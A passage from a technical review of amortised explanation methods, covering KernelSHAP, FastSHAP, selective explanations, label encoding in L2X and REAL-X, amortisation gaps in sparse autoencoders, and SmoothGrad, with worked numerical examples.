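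If KernelSHAP's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of masks, the explainer's squared error was about a fortieth of its targets'. In the review example, pooling 40 identical cases would reduce the error by the same factor. Photographs are never identical in this way, so the network must have combined information from many partly similar images.

Training took little computation compared with producing the targets. One pass through the training images took about as much computation as 3.65 extra masks per image, so 50 passes took about as much as 183. To match the total computation, Covert and colleagues gave KernelSHAP 2,440 masks per image, its default for 196 features, and trained the explainer on targets from 2,257 masks. The explainer was more accurate at every dataset size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with dataset size. On images outside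 the training set, it kept a clear advantage at most dataset sizes. Starting from the classifier's weights probably helped with the smallest datasets, since the network did not have to learn to recognise objects from 250 photographs.

The same approach works for data valuation, which scores how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy. With five samples per example on CIFAR-10, the amortised scores correlated at 0.81 with the reference values, compared with 0.58 for the raw estimates.

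Pooling works only if the errors are independent across inputs. For example, KernelSHAP can replace removed features with values from a random sample of 100 data rows. If every target uses the same 100 rows, an unusual row affects all the targets in similar ways, and the network learns its effect as if it were a bias. The ImageNette experiment did not have this problem because it replaced removed patches with zeros, which requires no random rows.

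### When the most accurate targets gave the worst explainer

Covert and colleagues also trained explainers on targets from SGD-Shapley. This method approaches the solution of KernelSHAP's regression in small steps, each based on a few random masks, and earlier work had found its estimates biased. SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error of the three estimators, but the explainer trained on its output was less accurate than the targets on all four measures (squared error, two kinds of correlation and agreement on the sign of each score). Explainers trained on KernelSHAP or permutation sampling had much lower squared error than their targets.

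Choosing the training target with the lowest squared error would therefore have been a mistake. A target's squared error is $B+N$, and training can average away only the variance, $N$. A target with a squared error of 0.10 that is all variance is more useful than one with a squared error of 0.06 that is all bias.

Bias cannot fully explain the failure, although Covert and colleagues attribute it to bias. A network that learned the average SGD-Shapley target perfectly would have a squared error of $B$, which cannot exceed the targets' error of $B+N$. The explainer's error was larger than its targets' error, so it must also have failed to learn their average.

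### Banzhaf values and LIME

Unbiased targets are not always enough to train an accurate network. The Banzhaf value averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features, weighting each subset equally. Most subsets of 196 patches contain about half of them, and half of a photograph is often enough to recognise a large object. Adding one more patch then changes the model's output little, so the scores are close to zero for most images and much larger for a few. LIME's scores follow a similar pattern.

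Squared error depends mainly on the few images with large scores. A network can reduce this error by fitting those images and predicting almost zero for the rest, which ranks the patches poorly in most images. For both methods, the explainer had a lower squared error than its targets but also a lower correlation with the reference scores. Shapley values are less affected by this problem because their fixed total keeps their scale more consistent.

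Covert and colleagues then rescaled every target to length 1. For Banzhaf values, this gave the explainer higher correlations than its targets, but also a higher squared error. For LIME, the correlations improved modestly, at least with the noisier targets. Rescaling also biases the targets, because noise usually makes an estimate longer, and dividing by that length shrinks the true part of the scores too much.

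### FastSHAP averages a similar kind of noise

FastSHAP does without targets and trains directly on KernelSHAP's regression error:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_S\Big(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}g_\theta(x)_i\Big)^2.$$

Here $v_x$ is the earlier $v$ for the input $x$, and the random subsets $S$ have probabilities proportional to KernelSHAP's weights $\pi(S)$.

As in KernelSHAP, the scores must have the right total, which FastSHAP can enforce by spreading any gap equally over the $d$ features:

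$$g_i\ \leftarrow\ g_i+\frac1d\Big(v_x(\text{all})-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_j g_j\Big).$$

Suppose the network gives "not" 0.50 and "good" 0.10. The scores add up to 0.60 instead of 0.40, so the correction subtracts 0.10 from each. The distance from the exact values of 0.45 and −0.05 falls from 0.16 to 0.07. *FastSHAP* proves that the correction brings the estimates closer to the exact values. It also proves that, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the loss under this constraint is lowest when the network outputs exact Shapley values.

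A single mask gives a poor estimate of these values. If the scores must add up to 0.40, the mask that keeps only "not" is best fitted by 0.10 for "not" and 0.30 for "good", and the mask that keeps only "good" by 0.80 for "not" and −0.40 for "good". Single random orderings give the same two pairs, which again average 0.45 and −0.05. With two words, FastSHAP therefore averages the same noise as an explainer trained on single-ordering targets, although the noise enters through the masks drawn during training.

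FastSHAP reduces this noise by processing several inputs at once, using several masks for each, and pairing each mask with its complement. In the two-word example, pairing removes the noise completely. Small batches may be part of the reason FastSHAP did poorly in Yang and colleagues' text experiments.

On tables of news articles, census records and company finances, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy. The best per-instance method, which pairs each random ordering with its reverse, needed 200 to 500. FastSHAP's advantage also held on a bank marketing table, where per-instance methods needed at least 200 runs to match it under each of three ways of handling missing features.

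The image results were more mixed. *FastSHAP* compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 with the same removal rule. Removing the patches that FastSHAP ranked highest reduced accuracy faster than removing those that KernelSHAP ranked highest (accuracy during removal averaged 0.42 for FastSHAP and 0.54 for KernelSHAP). But KernelSHAP's ranking was better when patches were added to an empty image, starting with the highest-ranked (0.86 against 0.78).

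Covert and colleagues compared stochastic amortisation with FastSHAP on ImageNette, using the same network design. The two had similar errors for the same total computation, and both were much more accurate than KernelSHAP. FastSHAP was slightly more accurate at the largest computation budget. It showed no visible disadvantage with 196 patches, despite the theoretical concern that its loss is a poor indicator of its error when there are many features.

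Stochastic amortisation is simpler and can be used more widely. In 2022, Chen and colleagues noted that amortised Shapley estimators had until then used only the least-squares formulation. Covert and colleagues' method can use any unbiased estimator, including permutation sampling, and also works for scores that have no natural regression problem, such as those in data valuation.

### Explainers pretrained on thousands of tables

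Newer work pools across many datasets instead of only across the inputs of one. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) presents ShapPFN, a network pretrained on 256,000 synthetic tables. Given a new table with known labels, it predicts the label of another row and outputs a score for each feature, without further training. The prediction is the sum of these scores and a base value. During training, a loss similar to FastSHAP's compares the sum of some features' scores with the network's average output when values from random rows replace the other features.

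On 14 datasets with few features, the scores explained 96% of the variance in KernelSHAP's scores, compared with 18% without the extra loss. They took 0.06 seconds to compute on average, while KernelSHAP took 610 seconds. Very noisy training was enough, because increasing the number of masks per table from two to eight made almost no difference, and increasing the number of replacement rows from two to eight raised the cosine similarity with KernelSHAP only from 0.981 to 0.989.

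Averaging noise may be only part of the reason for this agreement. ShapPFN explains its own predictions, so training can also reduce the loss by making the predictions easier to describe as a sum. ShapPFN was no less accurate than a similar network trained without this loss, but it cannot explain a separate model that is already in use.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, pretrain an explainer that can be applied to other models. It needs only a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them. The training targets are exact Shapley values for small synthetic tables and permutation-sampling estimates for larger ones. Fonseca and Stoyanovich vary the estimators and random seeds so that the explainer does not learn the bias of any single method. This helps if the methods' biases differ, but any bias they all share would remain.

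A larger source of error in ExplainerPFN is that models with identical predictions on a table can have different Shapley values, because they behave differently when features are missing. The explainer cannot distinguish these models, so it learns an average of their explanations. The misspelt review had the same problem, except that here the explainer averages across different models. Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept this and describe the result as "true to the data" rather than to the model.

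On 11 real datasets with a random forest as the explained model, the correlation with exact Shapley values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. On seven of them, a general-purpose pretrained network did better after receiving ten exact explanations of the forest. A few accurate examples from the model being explained can therefore be more useful than a very large number from other models.

*FW-Shapley* (2025) adapts the FastSHAP loss to Shapley values that weight subsets of different sizes differently. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes a version that also scores groups of features. In "not good", the scores could be 0.10 for "not", −0.40 for "good" and 0.70 for the pair. These scores match the model's output for every subset, so different masks no longer push the scores towards conflicting values.

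*OperatorSHAP* (2026) trains one explainer for neural operators, which are networks that turn one function into another, such as an initial temperature profile into a later one. The explainer learns from Shapley values computed on grids of several resolutions, so it pools information across resolutions as well as inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses amortisation to compare different definitions of the Shapley value. It trains the same kind of explainer for each definition, which avoids differences caused only by different estimation algorithms, though each explainer still has its own errors.

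### Does noise in the input average out too?

The theory concerns only random errors in the target for a given input, so these results do not imply that noise in the input averages out. A misspelt review or a photograph with altered pixels is a different input, with its own exact explanation. A network that learned perfectly from unbiased targets would give "not" a score of 0.45 in "not good" and 0.20 in "not goood". Its explanations would contain no sampling noise, but they would change as much under input noise as exact Shapley values do.

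An imperfect network's explanations may change less. In the pooled example, "not" scored about 0.44 with either spelling, but only because of the bias that made the second explanation wrong. The explanations could also change more, because a noisy input may lie outside the training distribution, where FastSHAP's proof does not apply. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for agents that learn by trial and error, but only for the states that the agent visits. Covert and colleagues tested their network on unseen photographs, but these came from the same collection as the training images and had no added noise.

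FastSHAP's correction gives some protection because it uses the model's actual prediction for the noisy input. Suppose the network gives "not" and "goood" the scores 0.40 and 0.00, as if the spelling were correct. With the misspelling, the scores should add up to only 0.20, so the correction subtracts 0.10 from each, giving 0.30 and −0.10. This reduces their distance from the exact values of 0.20 and 0.00 from 0.20 to 0.14. Some error remains because the correction divides the change equally between the words, although all of it should have gone to "not".

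The network could learn to handle input noise if its training paired noisy copies of an input with the explanation of the clean original. It would then learn to give "not" a score near 0.45 even in "not goood". This might suit someone who wants to know how the classifier treats the intended phrase, but it would misrepresent how the classifier reached its prediction for the misspelt one.

On ImageNette, KernelSHAP with about 20,000 masks per image had the same error as the explainer trained on 512-mask targets. A stability test on that dataset could use this many masks to limit the effect of KernelSHAP's sampling noise.

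## When is a stable amortised explanation wrong?

An amortised explainer can give stable but wrong explanations because it has learned too little about the kind of input it is explaining, because it signals the prediction through its choice of features, or because its network is too simple to compute the right answer. Each fault has a partial remedy, but switching to a per-instance method doesn't always help, because some per-instance methods also signal the prediction.

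### A phrase the explainer missed

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) includes a restaurant review whose writer prefers the pizza to that of most chains but finds it "not amazing on the cheese". A classifier labelled the review negative. Nearly exact Shapley values attributed the label partly to "not amazing", but an amortised explainer missed the phrase. Its squared error on this review was 0.31, compared with an average of 0.11 on Yelp reviews. The explainer would miss the phrase on every run, so comparing repeated runs would not reveal the mistake.

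Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't test whether the inputs with large errors are rare. But they trained their explainer on about 2,000 reviews, a tenth as many as Yang and colleagues used, so the training data may have contained hardly any phrases in which "not" reverses a word of praise.

To find such mistakes without computing exact explanations, they propose two uncertainty scores. Deep uncertainty trains $K$ explainers $g^1,\dots,g^K$ with different seeds and averages the variance of their scores over the $d$ features:

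$$u_{\text{deep}}(x)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}\big(g^1(x)_i,\dots,g^K(x)_i\big).$$

Learned uncertainty needs only one explainer. A second network $u$ learns to predict how far the explainer's output is from a sampled explanation $\tilde a(x)$:

$$\min_u\ \sum_j\Big(u(x_j)-\big\|g(x_j)-\tilde a(x_j)\big\|^2\Big)^2.$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 20 explainers to compute deep uncertainty. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the explainer's actual error. Adult contains census records, News contains data on online articles, and Toxigen contains texts that a model checks for toxic language.

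| Score | Adult | News | Yelp | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Learned uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Deep uncertainty measures training randomness, so it can't detect an error that all the explainers share. If all 20 overlook "not amazing", they agree and the score is low. In Yang and colleagues' results, much of an explainer's error appeared to be shared. Learned uncertainty can detect shared errors because it compares the explainer with an outside estimate, which may be why it did better on three of the four datasets. But that estimate is noisy, so a high score can also mean that the input is hard to explain by sampling.

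A user then chooses what share of inputs should keep their amortised explanation. This share is called the coverage, $\alpha$. On a separate calibration set, the method finds the threshold that a fraction $\alpha$ of the uncertainty scores do not exceed. New inputs above this threshold receive extra computation. If that takes $n$ model runs, the average cost per input is

$$1+(1-\alpha)\,n,$$

counting the amortised explanation as one run. For a 100-word review, 12 random orderings take 1,201 runs, so giving them to a fifth of the reviews costs about 241 runs per review on average.

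The table below shows how the scores separated the inputs at 50% coverage. The last column follows from the other two and is not a reported result.

| Dataset | Average error, all inputs | Half judged reliable | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.014 | below 0.003 | above 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | below 0.025 | above 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | below 0.07 | above 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | below 0.007 | above 0.057 |

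On Adult and Toxigen, the error is about eight times as large in one half as in the other, which the overall average doesn't show. The difference is much smaller on News, so the scores are less useful there.

### Mixing the amortised and sampled explanations

The obvious remedy for an unreliable explanation is to replace it with a sampled one, but the sampled one may be even worse. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore mix the two:

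$$\lambda\,g(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\tilde a(x).$$

Suppose the amortised explanation has a squared error of $b^2$, while the sampled one is correct on average with variance $V$. The expected squared error of the mixture is

$$\lambda^2b^2+(1-\lambda)^2V,$$

which is lowest at $\lambda=V/(V+b^2)$. With $b^2=0.04$ and $V=0.12$, the best weight is 0.75 and the mixture's error is 0.03, which is lower than that of either explanation alone.

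In practice, $b^2$ and $V$ are unknown. The method divides the calibration inputs into groups with similar uncertainty scores, computes a second sampled explanation $a'$ for each, and uses one weight per group:

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum\langle\tilde a-a',\ \tilde a-g\rangle}{\sum\|\tilde a-g\|^2}.$$

If the two sampled explanations have independent errors that average to zero, the numerator is $V$ on average and the denominator is $V+b^2$, so the formula gives the best weight. Yang and colleagues' local adaption uses fixed weights instead.

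On News and Toxigen, the sampled explanations were less accurate than the amortised ones. Replacing the flagged explanations with sampled ones raised the average error, but mixing the two lowered it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that on Yelp, applying the mixture to 20% of the reviews cut the error of the worst 5% of explanations by about 30%. It also raised the average rank correlation with the near-exact explanations from 0.2 to more than 0.3, which is still low.

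The mixture brings back some sampling noise, with a variance of $0.25^2\times0.12=0.0075$ in the numerical example, compared with 0.12 for the sampled explanation alone. The threshold could also make explanations less stable under input noise. If a typing error pushes a review's uncertainty score just over the threshold, the explanation switches from the amortised one to the mixture. The two typically differ by 0.10 in the example, so the explanation would change by about that much even if the typing error had no effect on the classifier. *Selective Explanations* measures accuracy and computation but not this effect.

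### Signalling the label through the choice of features

Extra computation helps when an explainer aims at the right target and misses. Some learned explainers have an objective that rewards a wrong explanation. L2X, the method in *Learning to Explain*, trains two networks together. A selector reads the whole input $x$ and chooses a set $S(x)$ of $k$ features. A predictor $q$ sees only those features and tries to reproduce the output $y$ of the explained model:

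$$\max_{S,\,q}\ \mathbb E\big[\log q\big(y\mid x_{S(x)}\big)\big],\qquad |S(x)|=k.$$

L2X chooses features partly at random during training. After training, it keeps the $k$ features that the selector weights highest, so it has no sampling noise.

L2X is meant to find the features that carry the most information about the output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert et al.) points out that this interpretation holds only if the predictor gives the true probability of the output given the selected values. Training the predictor jointly with the selector doesn't ensure this, because the predictor can also learn from which features the selector tends to choose.

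Suppose the selector may keep only one word of each restaurant review. It could keep the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one:

| Review | Word kept | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us | "The", in first position | negative |
| The soup was hot and the waiter looked after us | "us", in last position | positive |

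The predictor learns this code and reproduces every label, so the training objective is at its maximum. But "The" has nothing to do with the classifier's decision. The explanation is also very stable under input noise, because the selector keeps the first word whatever the customer misspells, as long as it still classifies the review as negative. The Jaccard index between the explanations is then 1.

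A code can convey a probability as well as a yes or no. A nine-word review has nine positions, which is enough to signal probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. For film reviews, L2X keeps ten words out of 400, which allows more than $10^{19}$ different choices. *Have We Learned to Explain?* proves that a single feature can encode the label, assuming that the input fully determines the label and that there are at least as many features as classes.

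The same paper introduces EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random masks, to detect such codes. A mask keeps each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input, so the positions of the kept features carry no information about the label. EVAL-X then predicts the label from the features that an explainer selected. The table gives the results for handwritten digits.

| Explainer | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
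|---|---|---|
| L2X, keeping one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

INVASE is another jointly trained explainer. L2X's 11.4% is close to guessing among ten digits. EVAL-X is almost never trained on a single pixel alone, so its figure for L2X is an extrapolation, but one pixel isn't enough to identify a digit anyway.

L2X does not always produce meaningless codes. In the original tests on film reviews, the explained model kept its label for over 90% of reviews when given only the ten selected words. People who read those words guessed the model's label with 84.4% accuracy, slightly better than the 83.3% for people who read whole reviews. Neither the model nor the people had learned a code from the selector, so the positions of the selected words alone can't explain these results. However, a selector that showed only negative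 words whenever the model's verdict was negative would do well on both tests, even if it left out praise that the model took into account.

### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X, the remedy in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, stops the predictor from learning the selector's code. The predictor trains only on random masks $r$, while the selector looks for a small set $S$ that does well with that predictor:

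$$\max_q\ \mathbb E\big[\log q(y\mid x_r)\big],\qquad \max_S\ \mathbb E\big[\log q(y\mid x_{S(x)})-\lambda\,|S(x)|\big].$$

If the selector keeps "The", that word gives the predictor no evidence for "negative", so the selector has to select words whose content predicts the label.

BASE-X in the table above uses the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly. The gap between 56.9% and 86.7% is therefore good evidence that separate training caused the improvement. However, EVAL-X somewhat favours REAL-X, because the REAL-X selector is optimised for a predictor with the same kind of training.

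A test with two radiologists avoids this problem. They ranked the explainers' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. This shows that REAL-X selected medically useful regions, but a model can also rely on regions that a radiologist would ignore.

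Explainers trained to imitate precomputed explanations have no jointly trained predictor that could learn to read a label encoded in the explanation. For explainers that do have one, *Have We Learned to Explain?* warns that the risk extends beyond masks, since a network trained to output the coefficients of a small linear model for each input could encode the label in those coefficients.

### A feature that decides which others matter

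A selector can also reveal the label while keeping only relevant features. Suppose half of a bank's loan applicants are employees and half are self-employed. For employees, the model gives a 0.90 probability of approval if their income is high and 0.10 if it is low. For the self-employed, it applies the same rule to savings. Income and savings are independent, and each is equally likely to be high or low.

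An explainer that may show one feature picks income for employees and savings for the self-employed. A high income alone implies an approval probability of

$$\tfrac12\times0.90+\tfrac12\times0.50=0.70,$$

because the applicant might be self-employed. But if the explainer picked income, the applicant must be an employee, and the probability is 0.90. Puli and colleagues express encoding as this difference. For some selected set $v$ with values $a$, knowing the explainer's choice $e(x)$ changes the probability of the label:

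$$P\big(y\mid x_v=a,\ e(x)=v\big)\ne P\big(y\mid x_v=a\big).$$

Employment status affects every decision here but never appears in an explanation. If a clerk enters the wrong status, this input noise switches the explanation from income to savings, although neither figure has changed. The switch correctly follows the model, but it is puzzling because the explanation doesn't show what caused it.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* tests this on three simulated tables in which the sign of one feature determines which others set the label. Jointly trained explainers selected that feature for only 24% to 62% of inputs, while REAL-X always selected it. But 3% to 11% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

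REAL-X worked on these tables because it could select as many features as it needed. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature, it left out the deciding feature on at least 80% of inputs in a simulated task. In an image task, the colour of some patches determined whether the upper or lower animal picture set the label. When REAL-X was limited to one patch, it selected the relevant animal on every image and never the colour.

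EVAL-X can reward this omission. Puli and colleagues therefore propose STRIPE-X, which takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for any information about the label that the choice of features adds. They estimate this information by training a classifier to predict which features the explainer chose, with and without the label. The table gives the scores for some explanations in the image task. Higher scores are better, and predicting without any features would score −0.69.

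| Explanation | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the relevant animal | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | −0.69 | −5.95 |

An explanation that always shows the lower animal selects features without using the input, so the selection can't encode anything. STRIPE-X ranks this explanation second, but it is a poor one whenever the upper animal determined the label.

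### Per-instance methods can encode too

Erasure search encoded the answer to the digit task by keeping a single 8, and a per-instance search can also leave out a deciding feature. For an employee with a high income and low savings, a per-instance search for the one feature that best predicts the model's approval compares probabilities of 0.70 for income, 0.50 for employment status and 0.30 for savings. It picks income and so encodes the answer, just as the learned selector did.

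*Learning to Explain* proves that an ideal L2X explainer would return the result of such a search for every input. The omission comes from asking for very few features, and it affects both amortised and per-instance methods.

Shapley values avoid this problem if the user sees all of them. For this applicant, the exact calculation gives the following scores, which add up to 0.40, the difference between the model's probability of 0.90 and the average of 0.50.

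| Feature | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 |
| Employment status | 0.20 |
| Savings | −0.10 |

Employment status gets a substantial score because it raises the prediction once the applicant's income or savings are known. A report that showed only the top feature would hide it again.

Language models that explain their own answers can make the same omission. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short texts that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. A final sentence either left the text as it was or told the reader to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the film's sentiment and every word it had used to decide. For more than 70% of the texts, it listed the right adjective but not the final sentence, which determined which adjective was right.

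### When the explainer's network is too simple

Even with a suitable objective and plenty of data, an amortised explainer is limited by what its network can compute. This limit is easy to study in sparse autoencoders, which explain a language model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute. Here, a feature is a pattern in those numbers rather than a part of the input.

The method assumes that an activation $h$ of $M$ numbers is a sum of a few patterns from a much larger collection of $N$. If the columns of a matrix $D$ contain the patterns and $z$ contains their strengths, then $h\approx Dz$, with most entries of $z$ equal to zero. Sparse coding finds the strengths by solving a problem for each activation:

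$$z^{*}(h)=\arg\min_z\ \|h-Dz\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The last term penalises the total strength and so favours solutions with few active features. A sparse autoencoder instead trains an encoder that computes the strengths in one pass,

$$z(h)=\max(0,\ Wh+b),$$

together with the patterns in $D$. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes it as an amortised solution to sparse coding for this reason. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's strengths and the best ones.

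O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that such an encoder can't always give the right answer, even where sparse coding theory guarantees that a right answer can be found. A case with three features and two numbers shows why. Let the patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=(-0.50,\,0.87),\qquad d_3=(-0.50,\,-0.87).$$

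Suppose the encoder multiplies the activation by each pattern and sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the encoder correctly returns (1, 0, 0). If the first two are both active, the activation is (0.50, 0.87) and the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which halves both strengths. Doubling the weights would correct this answer but make the first answer twice as large as it should be. Sparse coding with a very small penalty and no negative strengths gets both cases right.

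The general proof follows the same idea. Let $R_{ij}$ be the encoder's result for feature $j$, before negative values are set to zero, when only feature $i$ is active with strength 1. To get single features right, $R_{ii}$ must be 1 and every other entry must be zero or negative. When features $i$ and $j$ are both active, the result for $j$ is $1+R_{ij}$, which must also be 1, so $R_{ij}$ must be zero. The features then need $N$ independent responses, which is impossible because all the information passes through only $M$ numbers.

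This is a statement about the worst case. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier work showed that simple encoders can recover most randomly drawn combinations of features under suitable conditions. In their own experiments, they measure the gap on simulated data, usually with 16 features, three of them active, compressed into eight numbers. They score recovery by the average correlation between the true and recovered feature strengths.

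When the methods had to learn both the patterns and the strengths, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the others. In a separate test where the true strengths were available for training, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the simple encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features compressed into 200 numbers.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods, each with 16,896 features, on activations of 768 numbers from GPT-2, an early language model. For 500 features per method, one copy of GPT-4o described what each feature responded to, and another used the description to predict which new examples would activate the feature.

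| Method | How it finds the strengths | Median F1 of the predictions | Reconstruction error | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | one simple layer | about 0.6 | 0.061 | 36 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | two layers | 0.83 | 0.055 | 31 |
| Sparse coding | 100 optimisation steps for each activation | about 0.6 | 0.070 | 19 |

The best method here is amortised. A slightly larger encoder reconstructed the activations more accurately and gave features that were easier to describe, while solving for each activation improved neither. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they didn't tune sparse coding well enough at this scale, and they don't know why the larger encoder did so much better. The F1 score measures how predictable a feature is from its description, not whether the language model uses it.

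### Do these features survive small changes to the input?

A simple encoder can be more stable than sparse coding because it is less accurate. Suppose two patterns of length 1 point in directions only two degrees apart. Moving the activation from the first pattern to the second changes it by 0.035, but sparse coding with a very small penalty changes its answer from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is about 40 times as far. An encoder with small weights might return about (0.5, 0.5) for both activations. That answer hardly changes and still reconstructs each activation well, but it is wrong both times because each activation contains only one pattern.

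How often this matters depends on how many patterns nearly coincide. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) change the architecture and training so that the sparse strengths are close to uniquely determined. The patterns these models learn approximately satisfy a condition that rules out such near-duplicates among small groups of features. They aimed to reduce training randomness, and the modified autoencoders were more stable across training runs and reconstructed activations more accurately.

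Training randomness is a serious problem for ordinary sparse autoencoders. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. The paper shows that properties measured in a single training run can predict which features will reappear under another seed. A classifier trained to make this prediction on one small language model worked nearly as well on larger models of the same family as classifiers trained on those larger models. Like learned uncertainty, it flags unreliable explanations without a large ensemble.

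Other tests change the input. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) studies a model that takes molecules as strings of letters and symbols. The same molecule can be written as many different strings, depending on the starting atom. The paper uses the Jaccard index to compare the sets of features active for different strings of one molecule. Some features stayed active across strings, but stability depended on the layer and diverged in deeper ones. Because the chemistry is identical, a feature that represents a chemical property should not change. A change may still be faithful if the model itself processes the two strings differently.

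*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a test for ordinary text. The test searches for small token edits that disturb the correspondence between concepts and features, assuming that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly. That assumption fails for some edits. Removing "not" from "not amazing" reverses the meaning, though it is as small an edit as removing "the".

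In both tests, the edited text passes through the language model before reaching the autoencoder, so unstable features can come from the model's activations or from the encoder. Running sparse coding on the same activations with the same patterns would help distinguish these two sources. If the encoder's features changed much less than those of sparse coding, researchers would need to check the patterns for near-duplicates before treating the encoder's stability as an advantage.

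## Can per-instance explanations be made stable without a learned explainer, and at what cost?

Researchers can make a per-instance explanation more stable without training an explainer by averaging over noisy copies of the input, masked copies of it or retrained versions of the model, or by changing how the explanation divides credit between features. Each approach addresses a different source of instability, and most of them describe something slightly different from the original model. They also add computation, which can exceed the computation needed to train an explainer if there are many inputs to explain.

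### Averaging gradients over noisy copies

The gradient of an image classifier can fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved in small steps from one photograph to another that looked identical to a person. The classifier labelled every image on the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel changed considerably. Their remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the input $n$ times and average the gradients:

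$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

A model with one input shows the effect. Let $f(x)=x+0.04\sin(100x)$, a straight line with small ripples. Its gradient is $1+4\cos(100x)$, which is 5 at $x=0$ and −3 at $x=0.031$, although the output rises by only 0.031 between these points. With unlimited noisy copies, the average gradient is

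$$1+4\,e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}\cos(100x).$$

For $\sigma=0.03$ this stays between 0.96 and 1.04, but for $\sigma=0.01$ it still ranges from −1.4 to 3.4, so the noise has to be wide enough to span the ripples.

SmoothGrad makes explanations more stable under input noise because it averages over noisy copies of each input, and the copies of two nearby inputs cover largely the same region. An amortised explainer also pools information across inputs, but it uses real inputs from a dataset. Because SmoothGrad's copies are random, its average has sampling error. In the example with $\sigma=0.03$, an average over 50 copies typically differs from the true average by 0.40, and halving that error takes 200 copies.

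Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well and saw little change in the heatmaps beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye, since nobody knows the correct heatmap for a photograph. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies another problem with the noise, which pushes some pixels outside their valid range. For a completely black pixel, half of the noisy values are darker than black. The paper reports probabilities of leaving the range of up to 12.6%.

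### When smoothing makes different classifiers look alike

The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the averaged output, so SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a smoothed model (apart from sampling noise). Whether that gradient also describes the original model depends on the size of the change in question. In the rippled example, starting from $x=0$ with $\sigma=0.03$:

| Step | Actual rise in output | Predicted by the raw gradient | Predicted by the smoothed gradient |
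|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 0.490 | 2.500 | 0.522 |

The smoothed gradient is far better for the large step and far worse for the small one.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, looked for signs of this problem in real classifiers by comparing ResNet-50 with a version trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to an image. The robust version's raw gradients change much less when random noise alters the image, but it is 56.3% accurate, compared with 75.6% for the ordinary classifier.

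Bansal and colleagues explained 1,735 photographs that an ordinary classifier and a robust one both labelled correctly. They compared the robust classifier's raw gradients with SmoothGrad heatmaps from the ordinary one, averaged over 50 to 800 noisy copies. Averaging more copies made the ordinary classifier's heatmaps more similar to the robust one's. Their structural similarity, an index on which 1 means identical images, rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. Guided backpropagation, which cleans up gradients by discarding negative values, raised the index from 0.24 to 0.38.

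These heatmaps were still far from identical, since 1.4 times 0.24 is only about 0.33. Smoothing may also have uncovered evidence that both classifiers use, because two noisy measurements of the same thing agree better once the noise is gone, so the finding doesn't prove that the smoothed heatmaps are wrong. But someone who compared the two classifiers by these heatmaps would underestimate how differently they respond to small changes in pixels. Kiourti and colleagues give more direct evidence that gaining stability can mean losing faithfulness, because they found that SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness and last for fidelity.

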